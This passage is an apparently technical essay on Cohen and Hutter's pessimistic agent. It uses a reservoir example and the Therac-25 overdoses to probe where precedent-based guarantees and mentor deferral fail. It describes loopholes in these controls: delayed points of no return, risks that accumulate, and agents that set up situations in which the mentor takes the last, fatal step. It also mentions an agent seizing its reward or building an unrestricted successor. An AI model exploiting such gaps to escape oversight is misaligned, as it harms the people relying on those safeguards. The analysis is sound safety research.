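Cohen and Hutter construct the doom model as a program that runs the true world-model and checks at every step whether the event has happened. The agent's set of world-models includes this program only if it stays within the time and memory limits that apply to all of them. If those limits allow a total running time proportional to t² over t steps, the check at step t may take time proportional to t, which is enough to read the record once. If the program exceeds the limits, the theorem gives no assurance at any β.

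Weight depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which usually favor short descriptions. A higher β helps here because it lets lighter hypotheses into the covering set. The three events below differ in which requirement is hard to meet.

| Event | Computing needed for the check | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Spillway and outlet are closed with the reservoir full | Very little | Short |
| The last 400 gate settings match a particular irregular list | Little | Long, because it contains the list |
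| Some pattern of storms next month would overtop the dam with the gates as they are | A search through a vast number of patterns | Short |

This distinction qualifies Cohen's remark that designers need only an upper limit on the computational complexity of a bad outcome. Designers can use that limit to work out which world-models the agent must have, but the right β depends on the length of the outcome's description. To protect against a disaster they cannot describe, they must therefore still guess how long its description would be.

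Reservoir engineers don't have to include every world-model within some computing limit. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem also holds for any set of world-models that includes each member's doom version for every event in a chosen collection. The engineers could use all combinations of gate settings and water levels as the collection and decide how much weight each gets. They would then know exactly what the agent guards against, but they would lose protection against failures that nobody thought to include.

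### How many events one setting covers

Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for one event at a time, but protecting against a thousand dangerous sequences does not multiply the failure probability by a thousand. They do not draw this conclusion themselves.

In the reservoir calculation, failure requires the true world-model's weight to fall to 0.05 at some point. If the weight stays above 0.05, the doom model of every event with a relative weight of 1/5,000 or more stays in the covering set until that event happens. This one condition protects against all of those events together, so with a probability of at least 75 percent, the agent never causes the first occurrence of any of them. Adding up the failure probabilities of separate events would also cover all single actions, but it gives a valid but looser bound.

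The group is finite. Each of its doom models starts with at least 0.00004 of the agent's belief, and the true model has already taken 0.20, so there is room for at most 20,000 of them. (Events that always first happen at the same moment share one doom model and count once.)

Since no β below one covers every event, some unprecedented sequences always fall outside the group. The agent may still avoid them, because an agent that avoids a broad event also avoids every narrower event within it. Suppose the disaster requires both sets of gates to be closed, with the reservoir full, at 3:17 on a Thursday afternoon. The exact description may be too long, but the description without the time is shorter and also has no precedent, so the doom model for that broader event can stop the agent. The theorem fails to cover the disaster only if every unprecedented event that contains it has too little weight.

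### The price of a longer description

The bound can be turned around to find the β that a given level of safety requires. If δ is the highest failure probability that the designers will accept, it is enough that

1 − β ≤ δ × c_E × w(μ)

Suppose that c_E is ½ for a one-bit description and halves with each further bit, and that the designers accept a failure probability of 0.01. The table gives the largest share of belief that the agent may leave out, first with w(μ) = 0.01 and then with w(μ) = 0.5.

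| Length of description | c_E | 1 − β if w(μ) = 0.01 | 1 − β if w(μ) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 bits | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Five typed characters take up forty bits in a standard encoding. At that length, with w(μ) = 0.01, the required β is so close to one that it lies between one and the next smaller number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

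The last column shows how much a mentor-led start can help. If the operator runs the reservoir for a few years first, the evidence can raise the true model's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, and the designers can then allow the agent to leave out fifty times as much. That offsets fewer than six extra bits of description. The benefit is greater when the true model starts with a very small weight, as an accurate model of a whole river basin probably would.

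But the operator cannot raise the true model's weight to one. Every doom model whose event has not happened stays in fixed proportion to the true model, so it gains weight whenever the true model does. If the relative weights of those events add up to one, the true model can never have more than half of the agent's belief. Experience without the event also doesn't change c_E, so the penalty for the description stays the same.

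Covering long sequences requires a very small 1 − β when every step has to be spelled out. Suppose the reservoir has 20 basic operations, and the designers give all sequences of a fixed length equal relative weights that add up to one. There are 8,000 sequences of three operations, and with w(μ) = 0.01, covering them requires a 1 − β of about 10⁻⁸. There are about ten trillion sequences of ten operations, and covering them requires a 1 − β of about 10⁻¹⁷. But a long sequence with a simple pattern can be covered with a much larger 1 − β than its length suggests. For example, "the outlet stays closed for ten days running" takes ten actions but has a short description. So the reply to the sequence form works best for combinations that follow a simple rule, and worst for long, irregular ones.

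This protection also limits the agent's useful actions, because the doom models do not distinguish a harmful first occurrence from a useful one. Suppose the best response to an exceptional storm is to open the spillway and the outlet fully at the same time, and no one has done that since the agent started. If this event has as much weight as the dangerous closure, a β that blocks the closure also blocks the opening. The agent must then find a response with a precedent or leave the opening to the operator. The agent would outperform the operator largely by combining known operations in new ways, which this protection restricts.

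### The Therac-25 overdoses

Accident investigators have documented disasters of this kind. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed two fatal overdoses at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. The center had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first overdose.

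On March 21, 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry, and pressed the return key several times to skip the other values, which were right. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" with a low-priority pause. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when it paused. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but the patient may have received 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations. He died five months afterward. On April 11, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

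The correction was lethal because it was fast. Once the operator had entered the mode and reached the bottom of the screen, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam. It checked for mode changes only during the first part of that time. If she made a correction later and finished before the eight seconds ended, the screen showed the new mode and the turntable moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed at their X-ray values. X-ray treatment needs an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the beam passes through equipment that absorbs much of it. In the electron position, that equipment was out of the beam's path.

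Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by working through the whole procedure rather than examining each keystroke separately. The physicist needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. AECL's engineers still could not reproduce it until he told them that the keystrokes had to be entered quickly.

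The case supports the objection's first premise, because each keystroke was routine, and so was the whole sequence when typed more slowly. To test the reply, suppose a pessimistic agent had been typing, with the operator as its mentor. Whether the theorem could have protected the patient depends on the length of the shortest description that distinguishes the fatal sequence from the harmless ones.

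Leveson and Turner describe the sequence in one sentence. The operator entered the mode, went to the command line at the bottom of the screen, moved up to change the mode, and was back at the command line within eight seconds. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent's language has 64 basic terms for keys, screen positions, order and elapsed time, so that each term takes 6 bits. A 36-bit description could consist of "command line", "mode changed", "command line", "in that order", "within" and "eight seconds". With w(μ) = 0.01 and an accepted failure probability of 0.01, 1 − β must then be about 10⁻¹⁵. In a language without terms for elapsed time, the description would be longer and the agent would have to be more pessimistic.

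A broader description could use fewer terms, but it would also need to have no precedent. "The operator moves the cursor up" needs perhaps two terms, but she had done that many times without harm, so its doom model would have had no weight left. A useful description has to be narrow enough to exclude every slow correction in the record and short enough for its doom model to keep some weight. "A mode correction completed within ten seconds" would work if nobody had been that fast before. Leveson and Turner don't report the speed of earlier corrections, but an earlier fast one at Tyler would probably have injured someone, since a fast correction reliably produced the overdose once the physicist knew how to do it.

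By April 11 the event had a precedent. If the agent had taken over the keyboard between the two accidents and inherited the record, the theorem would not have protected it from repeating the sequence. It would have had to learn from the consequences of the first accident, but the staff had misread them, and the center returned the machine to service on April 7, convinced that it was working properly.

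AECL's first remedy shows how broad a prohibition can be when people know that something is dangerous. On April 15, AECL told users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch in the open position. An operator who made a mistake then had to re-enter the whole prescription. The ban could be described very briefly, and it covered the fatal sequence along with every safe use of the key. It could not have come from the precedent theorem, because operators had used the key harmlessly for years.

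The agent's protection would have had a different drawback. Leveson and Turner report that the operator had become faster with experience. An agent with a 1 − β of 10⁻¹⁵ could not have done the same on its own, because each new level of typing speed is an unprecedented event with a fairly short description. The operator would have had to reach each level first. The agent would have avoided the accident by refusing a kind of improvement that is normally harmless.

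An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same programming error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine. The failures might occur three times a week and then stop for months. He traced them to unusual ways of editing the entries that experienced users did not use. This is some evidence for being suspicious of a sequence of ordinary keystrokes just because the sequence is new, as the pessimistic agent is.

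Another fault in the Therac-25 can't be described as a sequence of keystrokes. *Therac++*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the program raised an internal counter each time it ran its set-up test, and that the counter returned to zero on every 256th run. At zero, the program skipped its check of the equipment in the beam's path. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine could turn on a full-strength beam in the wrong position. To an agent that couldn't see the counter, the fatal press would have looked the same as hundreds of safe ones, unless the agent worked out the counter's value from the timing of everything since the machine started.

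### Whether such an agent would be useful

The calculations give some support to Cohen's doubt that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be useful, because at a very high β the agent leaves many first uses of the gates to the operator.

Rohin Shah, who shares that doubt, compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalize an agent for having large effects, good or bad. Neither method includes information about what people value. An impact measure that prevents the flooding of a valley may also prevent a successful flood defense, and a doom model for a new combination of gates likewise doesn't distinguish between the two. Shah still agrees with the aim of pessimism, because he thinks it would be enough, in a sense, to keep AI systems from doing extreme, high-impact things in new situations.

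He takes Cohen to mean that a sufficiently pessimistic agent may end up always deferring to its mentor, which goes further than the proofs allow. By Corollary 7, the probability of deferring tends to zero for every β below one, including 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. But the performance results hold only in the limit, so an agent that takes over from its mentor only after a million years, and then does as well as the mentor, would satisfy them.

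Cohen expects some benefits at much lower levels of pessimism. His intuition is that keeping the agent from seizing control of its own reward takes far less pessimism than strongly guaranteeing against the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The plausible hypothesis that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction should carry substantial weight, whereas a model that predicts doom may start with almost none.

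For a practical system, Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst world-model with an adversary. Given the agent's plan, the adversary would look for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but in which the plan turns out badly. To stop the three-part closure at the reservoir, it would have to find the combination before the agent completed it. Cohen warns that practical approximations might lose the safety results altogether. That could happen, for example, if the adversary overlooked the dangerous combination.

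## Catastrophes that become unavoidable before they happen

Even if the covering set contains the right doom model, the precedent theorem restricts only the action that brings the history into the event. If an earlier action has already made the event certain, blocking this final action does not prevent it. The objection can therefore still apply in a new form, in which a precedented action causes a disaster that appears in the history only later.

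### A week at the reservoir

Suppose each step is a day. The water is at the top of its normal band, with room for another 10 million cubic meters below the crest, and melting snow brings in 3.5 million a day. The spillway can pass 3 million a day and the outlet gates 2 million, so together they can keep the water from rising. On day 1 the agent closes the spillway for inspection, as the operator has often done at high water. The crew removes the lifting gear, which takes two weeks to refit. With only the outlet gates open, the reservoir gains 1.5 million a day, and on the evening of day 7 the gauge shows water over the crest.

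Let the event be "someone acts when the latest gauge reading is above the crest". The environment completes this event by producing such a reading, because every action then available counts as the event. The point of no return was the closure on day 1, seven steps earlier.

On the morning of day 8, the event's doom model predicts zero reward whatever anyone does. Every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent defers. The operator opens the outlet a little wider or does nothing, the event happens by his action, and the dam fails. As the theorem guarantees, the agent did not make the event happen by its own action. Deferring on day 2 would not have helped, since the operator already had no way to save the dam.

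The doom model of another event might have stopped the closure. One candidate is the event "The spillway is closed with the reservoir full during heavy melt", if it has no precedent and enough weight. The gap matters when no such event covers the closure itself.

Control engineers have long dealt with the same problem. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out that a controller can't ensure safety just by avoiding failure states at each step, because a system can reach a state where it has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure. They use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. While the system is inside the kernel, some action always keeps it there. Once it leaves, as the reservoir did on day 1, it fails within a finite time.

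Their definition applies to systems without chance. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends it to random systems by requiring that failure be avoidable with probability one. It also defines a "viable set" of the state-action pairs that keep the system viable. A large enough storm is always possible, so a real reservoir would probably have no viable states under the probability-one requirement, and a usable definition has to allow some probability of failure.

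### What planning ahead can prevent

The agent plans beyond its next action, so it does have some reason to avoid the closure on day 1. Cohen and Hutter don't calculate how strong that reason is, but it follows from their definition of value. Under the doom model, a plan that closes the spillway earns at most seven rewards of 1 and then nothing:

value ≤ (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 1 − γ⁷

The plan's pessimistic value can't exceed this ceiling while the doom model is in the covering set, and the theorem already bounds the chance that the doom model leaves the set. The same calculation gives a ceiling for longer delays.

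| Discount factor γ | Event after 7 days | After 30 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Suppose the agent could instead leave the spillway open, a plan with a pessimistic value of 0.50. With γ = 0.99 it would leave it open, because closing is worth at most 0.07. With γ = 0.9 it might close the spillway if each of the seven days brought nearly the full reward. The ceiling on the fatal plan's value first exceeds 0.50 at a delay of 7 days for γ = 0.9, 69 days for γ = 0.99 and 693 days for γ = 0.999. A far-sighted agent therefore usually avoids the closure, but a good enough reward can outweigh this preference.

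The protection also weakens when the disaster is possible but not certain, because the agent takes the worst case over world-models but averages over chance outcomes within each one. If the closure leads to overtopping on day 7 with probability p, the ceiling rises to 1 − pγ⁷. With γ = 0.99, a 50 percent chance gives a ceiling of 0.53, and a 10 percent chance gives 0.91, which does little to deter the agent.

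The delay that matters is the time between the last chance to prevent the catastrophe and the catastrophe itself. If the crew could refit the lifting gear in a day, the agent would still have a reason to reopen the spillway after closing it. That reason would grow stronger as the water rose, because the agent would have fewer rewards left to collect before the predicted catastrophe.

Some methods for penalizing side effects lose this incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) examines penalties that compare each result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the previous step. Suppose the agent lets a vase fall from a tall building. Just before the vase hits the ground, doing nothing would also end in a broken vase, so the agent is not penalized for the breakage. Forecasting the effects of each action solves this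 case but not others. In the paper's example, an agent must open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome and the agent has no incentive to close the door. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the task. A doom model has no moving baseline, so its prediction still applies until the event happens.

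A larger penalty could offset a longer delay. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty for failure is enough to make the best controller also safe, and that raising it further doesn't hurt performance. Designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, because it depends on the rewards, the discounting and the behavior of the system. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't allow a larger penalty, because its lowest possible reward is zero. After a delay of n steps, the doom model can therefore lower a plan's value by at most γⁿ. Raising β adds more world-models to the covering set but doesn't change that limit.

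*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design that does have an adjustable penalty. The agent averages over its world-models in the ordinary Bayesian way. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent yields to a mentor when its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less.

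Suppose the agent gives a share s of its belief to world-models in which closing the spillway leads to overtopping after n steps and a reward of −L forever after. Under Ebtekar and Cohen's definition of value, the closure is then worth at most 1 − s(L + 1)γⁿ. To deter a delayed disaster as strongly as an immediate one, the designers must multiply L + 1 by 1/γⁿ. For a 30-day delay, this factor is 1.35 with γ = 0.99 and about 24 with γ = 0.9. For a year's delay with γ = 0.9, it is about 5 × 10¹⁶. A larger L also makes the agent yield to its mentors in more situations, most of them harmless.

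Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough for a given event, the agent's own planning never triggers that event before a mentor does. Their example is the completion of a catastrophic sequence of actions, so the guarantee concerns the last action in the sequence. If such an event does occur, the agent immediately yields to the mentor, who can take precautions up to shutting the agent down. They acknowledge that this may be too late if the agent has already built a successor without the same restrictions, because the mentor may be powerless to stop it. The point of no return would then be when the agent built the successor.

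### Making the point of no return the event

Cohen replies by choosing a different event. "An action that eventually causes E, with probability at least p" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the agent takes that action. At the reservoir, this forecast event happens with the closure on day 1, a week before the gauge shows overtopping. The forecast event has its own doom model, in which rewards stop on day 1, so the theorem applies directly to the closure and discounting no longer matters. "Everyone is probably about to be dead" is an event of this kind. The paper's informal reading of the theorem also takes E to be the set of histories that cause a catastrophe, so the event already includes the forecast.

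Changing the event in this way reduces the difficulty rather than just moving it one step back. Without chance, whenever the dam can still be saved, some action keeps it savable, as in the viability kernel. With chance, bad weather can make the forecast event unavoidable, but the probability of this is limited. Suppose the event occurs when even the best rescue plan leaves at least a 50 percent chance of overtopping, and the best plan now leaves a 1 percent chance. If people follow that plan, then by Doob's inequality there is at most a 2 percent chance that bad weather ever raises the chance of overtopping to 50 percent.

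Cohen cautions that checking the forecast event may exceed the agent's computing limits even when checking E does not. The agent can tell whether water is over the crest from the latest reading, but to check the forecast event it must predict the melt, the weather, the crew's progress, and what it and the operator will do next.

Under the earlier example's limits, with a total running time proportional to t², each check may take time proportional to t. If the true world-model uses its full allowance, rerunning it over the record takes time proportional to t², so the check runs out of time before predicting even one day. Broader limits, such as all polynomial running times, remove this obstacle, but the number of possible futures remains a problem. With 20 operations and 50 possible combinations of reading and reward, each day has 1,000 possible continuations and a week has 10²¹. For a fixed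 week this is a constant factor, which such limits ignore, so the event formally qualifies even though nobody could run the check. "Eventually" sets no fixed horizon, and an exhaustive search takes exponentially longer as the horizon grows.

Predicting the later choices can be harder still, because a check that forecasts what the agent will really do has to compute the agent's decisions. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates those decisions by going through every possible history up to a planning horizon. Estimating values within 0.01 requires a horizon of 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99. With 1,000 continuations per step, that is 10¹³² or 10¹³⁷⁷ histories, and the algorithm evaluates each one in every world-model in the covering set. A world-model that ran this algorithm at every step would generally need far more time than the limits allow.

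The designers can avoid predicting the agent by asking whether any plan could still save the dam, but this requires a search through all plans. A simpler method is to replace the forecast with a rough rule, such as "at the present inflow and with the gates as they are, the water will pass the crest within ten days". This rule takes only a little arithmetic to check, and it would catch the closure on day 1, when 10 million cubic meters of room is filling at 1.5 million a day. But it would also flag a closure that the crew could reverse in an hour, and it would miss a closure just before a storm that hasn't yet reached the rivers. The agent's set of world-models contains the doom models of many such rules without anyone listing them, and each one protects the dam only to the extent that it resembles the true forecast.

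The threshold p must also suit the mentor's record. Suppose the operator's routine closures each leave a 0.5 percent chance of overtopping. The event "a chance of at least 0.1 percent" then has a precedent from the first closure, and its doom model has no weight left. The event "a chance of at least 50 percent" has no precedent, but avoiding it still allows a 49 percent risk. A useful threshold must lie above the risks the operator has already taken and below those the designers can't accept. If the operator has taken an unacceptable risk and been lucky, no such threshold exists.

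### Many small risks

A risk threshold for single actions does not limit their combined risk. Suppose the agent carries out a thousand familiar gate operations, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing overtopping. If nothing else changes, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Each operation is well below a threshold of 1 percent, so the forecast event for that threshold never happens. The theorem's failure probability doesn't accumulate, because its bound already covers the agent's whole lifetime. But each operation adds to the risk that the environment will complete a disaster after an action the theorem permits.

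Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) center their model on this kind of risk in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe across all the steps. The steps needn't be independent, because each payoff is conditional on survival so far.

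Ordinary learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero, which is too weak for catastrophes. If the risk at step t is 0.1 divided by the square root of t, the average risk over 10,000 steps is only 0.2 percent, but the agent is almost certain to cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also considers the sum of the losses, interpreted as the total irreversible damage. A sum suits gradual harm, such as a spillway losing a little concrete each time water runs over it.

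An agent needs many trials to detect a small risk, because it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. If each operation carries a 0.1 percent risk, the first 500 have a 61 percent chance of passing without incident, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence that there is no risk.

Planning helps less here than it does against the spillway closure. Under the doom model for overtopping, a plan that earns a reward of 1 a day and runs a 0.1 percent risk each day has a value of (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.999γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 0.91, so if no other world-model in the covering set rates the plan lower, the agent prefers it to a riskless plan worth 0.85, even though following it for a thousand days would probably destroy the dam. For γ = 0.999 the value falls to 0.50 and the agent chooses the riskless plan.

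An event can also be defined by accumulated risk, such as "the actions so far have together carried at least a 5 percent chance of overtopping". If each operation carries an independent 0.1 percent chance, this event first happens at the 52nd operation. The event's doom model can stop the agent there, even though the 52nd operation is no riskier than the first.

The check takes a lot of computation because it needs a forecast for every past action as well as the present one. Under the t² limits, each forecast would have to take a fixed amount of time, however long the record had become. The description is also longer than that of a single-action forecast. If the rule for combining risks and the 5 percent limit add ten bits, and each added bit halves the event's relative weight, then 1 − β must be about a thousand times smaller.

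Such a limit may also hold for only one step. If leaving the gates alone carries even a small risk, then at the 52nd step every action takes the total past 5 percent. The agent defers and the operator carries on as usual, so passing 5 percent now has a precedent and no longer stops the agent. The designers could rely on further limits at 10 percent, 15 percent and so on, but each would stop the agent only once. If leaving the gates alone carries no risk, the limit holds, but only because the agent stops operating the gates or hands the riskier decisions to the operator.

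Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the risk beyond what the operator would have taken in the same situations. Ordinary operation and deferring then use up none of the allowance. But checking the event requires predicting, for every step in the record, what the operator would have done and how risky that choice would have been.

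## When the mentor takes the last step

The precedent theorem limits only the agent's actions, so any event may still happen for the first time on a step the mentor chooses. In the week at the reservoir, this exception did no harm because the dam was already lost when the operator took over on day 8. But an operator can also take over while the dam is safe and then make the move that endangers it.

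Cohen and Hutter infer from the theorem that a catastrophe people trust the mentor not to cause will probably never happen, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either. This is valid if the mentor is safe in every history the agent can bring about, but not if he is safe only in the histories he would have reached alone, which may be all his record can show.

### An inspection with the reservoir full

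Suppose the operator inspects the spillway on the first of May each year. When he runs the reservoir alone, he opens the outlet in April to lower the water, so the inspection is harmless. He goes by the calendar and has never needed to read the gauge first. In several autumns he has kept the reservoir full with the outlet closed, but he has never closed both sets of gates while it was full, and he never would when working alone.

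The agent earns more reward when the reservoir holds more water, so one spring it keeps the water at the top of the band and the outlet shut, which has precedent from the autumns. The doom model for the three-part closure is in the covering set, so the agent won't close the spillway itself. But on the first of May it happens to defer to the operator, who closes the spillway as he does every year. The two-day storm would now bring 12 million cubic meters into a reservoir with room for 10 million and no open gate.

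The theorem still holds when the mentor takes the last step. Cohen writes in his post that if the event ever happens, it will be because the mentor took the action that made it happen. That is true of the last action, but the agent set up the situation that made that action dangerous.

Pessimism doesn't prevent this because the agent is defined to evaluate a plan as if it will carry out every later step itself. Cohen and Hutter don't discuss this point. "Keep the reservoir full and leave the spillway open" is a good plan even under the doom model, because nothing in the plan triggers the event. The operator's inspection isn't part of the plan, so it doesn't lower the plan's value.

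The deferral rule doesn't help either, because it isn't pessimistic about the mentor. The agent estimates the value of the mentor's policy in one world-model, which it draws at random by weight. If the doom model has a weight of 0.00002, the agent draws it on average once in 50,000 times. The rest of the time, it usually draws a model in which the inspection looks harmless, so the coming inspection doesn't make it less likely to defer.

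If the designers tried to repair the rule by giving the mentor's policy a pessimistic value too, the agent would defer only when every plan looked worthless, and it would lose the exploration it needs to match its mentor. The agent already compares the pessimistic values of all deterministic plans, and a deterministic mentor's policy is one of them, so that policy could never score higher than the agent's best plan.

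The agent has no motive to lead the operator into the closure, because the doom model predicts zero reward no matter who causes the event. But the agent's plans leave out the operator's next move.

### How safe the mentor has to be

A simple bound, derived here from the theorem, shows what the inference needs. Let η be the highest chance that the mentor's next action completes E, taken over all the histories that the agent can bring about before E happens. Let N be the expected number of times the agent defers before then. Adding the two ways in which E can happen gives

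probability that E ever happens ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)) + η × N

If η is zero, the second term disappears and the inference holds. If η is one in 10,000 and the agent defers 300 times, the mentor adds at most 3 percent. If η is one half, the bound is useless after two deferrals. A higher β shrinks the first term but not η, and it may increase N, because a more pessimistic agent tends to defer more often.

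A large η may not show in the operator's own record. In the springs he managed alone, he never had an opportunity to complete the three-part closure, so an observer would have counted no dangerous steps. But with the reservoir full and the outlet shut on the first of May, the probability that he completes it is close to one.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the exception matters less over time, because the probability of deferring tends to zero. But that doesn't limit N. For example, an agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t would defer about 10 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 14 times in the first million, and it would never stop deferring.

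Their warning that a watching mentor may not recognize a dangerous sequence also applies here. A deferral can put the operator in a situation he didn't create and would have avoided, so the inference that the catastrophe will never happen holds only if he recognizes the danger.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, states the stronger assumption explicitly. Her agent can delegate any action to an advisor, who plays the mentor's part. She calls an advisor "sane" if, in every state, he takes only actions that preserve the best long-run value still attainable from that state, and has more than some minimum chance of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. These states include ones that only the agent would have reached, so the reservoir operator is not sane by this definition, even though his own conduct has never put the dam at risk. From this assumption, Kosoy derives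 a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy, for a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

Other guarantees compare the agent with what the mentor would do, even if that is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues allow a suboptimal mentor and count only the risk the agent adds to the mentor's in the situations it meets. Suppose that closing the spillway on that first of May carries a 30 percent risk of disaster. If the agent asks for help and the operator closes it, both have a 70 percent chance of avoiding disaster at that step, so the agent's measured shortfall is zero. The guarantee therefore depends on how safely the operator acts in a situation that the agent chose.

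*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a stricter comparison for its reward guarantee, in which the agent and the mentor start from the same state and each then follows its own course. In the reservoir example, the agent would be compared with an operator who ran the reservoir all spring and drew the water down before the inspection, so losing the dam would count against the agent even if the operator had closed the last gate. The paper criticizes guarantees that compare the two only in the states the agent reaches, including Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee, because they ignore whether the mentor would have reached better states.

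### Actions the mentor would never take

The exception is harmless for one kind of event. Let E be the set of histories whose latest action is one the mentor had no chance of taking at that point. The mentor can't make E happen, and the precedent theorem makes it unlikely that the agent will be the first to do so. This gives Corollary 12, which Cohen and Hutter title "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches one, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take.

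The corollary requires a program that can tell, within the agent's computing limits, whether the mentor's chance of taking an action is exactly zero, and this is hard to achieve with a human mentor. People also make slips. If the operator has one chance in a billion of moving any gate to any position, no action has zero chance, so the event is empty and the corollary rules out nothing.

The designers could move the limit to actions that the mentor takes less than one time in a thousand. This brings the exception back, because the mentor sometimes takes such actions himself. With 20 basic operations, 19 could fall below the limit, giving him up to a 1.9 percent chance of taking one of them at each deferral. Once he did, the event would have a precedent and its doom model would have no weight left.

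Even when the corollary applies, it covers each action separately and doesn't limit their combined effect. Suppose that every evening the operator stores or releases half a million cubic meters of water, with equal probability. The reservoir starts with room for 16 million. After twenty evenings, the water will be within 2 million of its starting level about three times in four. Storing on all twenty evenings would leave room for only 6 million, which is too little for the storm if the spillway is closed. The probability of this is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

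An agent that earns more from stored water might store on all twenty evenings. Each evening it would take an action that the operator takes half the time, so it would never violate Corollary 12. The corollary implies only that the mentor had a nonzero probability of producing the whole run. For a run of forty evenings, that probability is about one in a trillion. To keep the agent away from runs that its mentor would almost never produce, the designers would have to bound the probability of whole runs, as some imitation learners do.

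Kosoy's agent relies on a very similar test of single actions, and in her setting that test is enough. The agent takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the present state. A sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so an action that passes the test won't destroy it. After twenty evenings of storing, the reservoir's water is high, and the advisor must be sane in that state too. The test works for sequences because Kosoy assumes that the advisor is safe in every state a sequence leads to, which Corollary 12 does not assume.

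The precedent theorem can still restrict the run, since "twenty evenings of storing in a row" is an event. If the doom model for that event is in the covering set, the agent stores on nineteen evenings and then stops. But if it defers to the operator on the twentieth, he stores with probability one half. His chance of completing the run has risen from one in a million to one in two, although his habits haven't changed.

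### The coin-flipping mentor

Cohen and Hutter's Coin-flip Mentor Example is an extreme case of this, in which an event is improbable under the mentor alone but certain under the agent. They use it to show that an agent with β close to one does not become indistinguishable from its mentor. As in the earlier toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of one half.

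An outside observer watches the choices and considers whether the coin is fair or has a small bias toward heads. The event happens when the observer becomes 99 percent certain of the bias, which means odds of 99 to 1. If the observer starts with even odds and takes the biased coin to land heads 51 percent of the time, each heads multiplies the odds in favor of bias by 1.02, and each tails multiplies them by 0.98.

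If the mentor made every choice, the odds would be a martingale, because the average of 1.02 and 0.98 is 1. By Doob's inequality, the chance that the odds ever reached 99 to 1 would be at most 1 in 99, so this mentor would probably never cause the event.

Theorem 15 states that, with the agent in charge, the long-run share of heads stays above one half by some fixed margin, with probability one and at any β. Cohen and Hutter prove this from the agent's performance. The mentor's policy is always worth 0.75, the average of the two rewards, so by Corollary 6 the agent's plan must be worth at least about 0.75 at every step in the long run.

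Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has just chosen tails. If heads never pulled ahead of tails in the count from that point on, the most valuable order would be to alternate, because that takes each heads as early as possible. Its value is

½ + ½ × γ/(1 + γ) = 0.737

This is below 0.75, so it can't happen late in the agent's life. After each tails, heads must outnumber tails within a limited number of steps. For γ = 0.9, the proof gives a limit of 48 steps, so the long-run share of heads is at least 51.04 percent.

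Cohen and Hutter call it a simple consequence that the observer becomes certain with probability one. A check of the proof shows that this also requires the bias in the observer's hypothesis to be small enough, a condition they don't state. If the hypothesis is 51 percent heads, the odds in its favor grow in the long run when the actual share of heads is above about 50.5 percent, so the guaranteed 51.04 percent is enough. If the hypothesis were 55 percent heads, the share would have to exceed 52.5 percent, which the proof doesn't guarantee. The guaranteed share is also lower for a far-sighted agent, at only 50.07 percent when γ = 0.99.

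### How both theorems can be true

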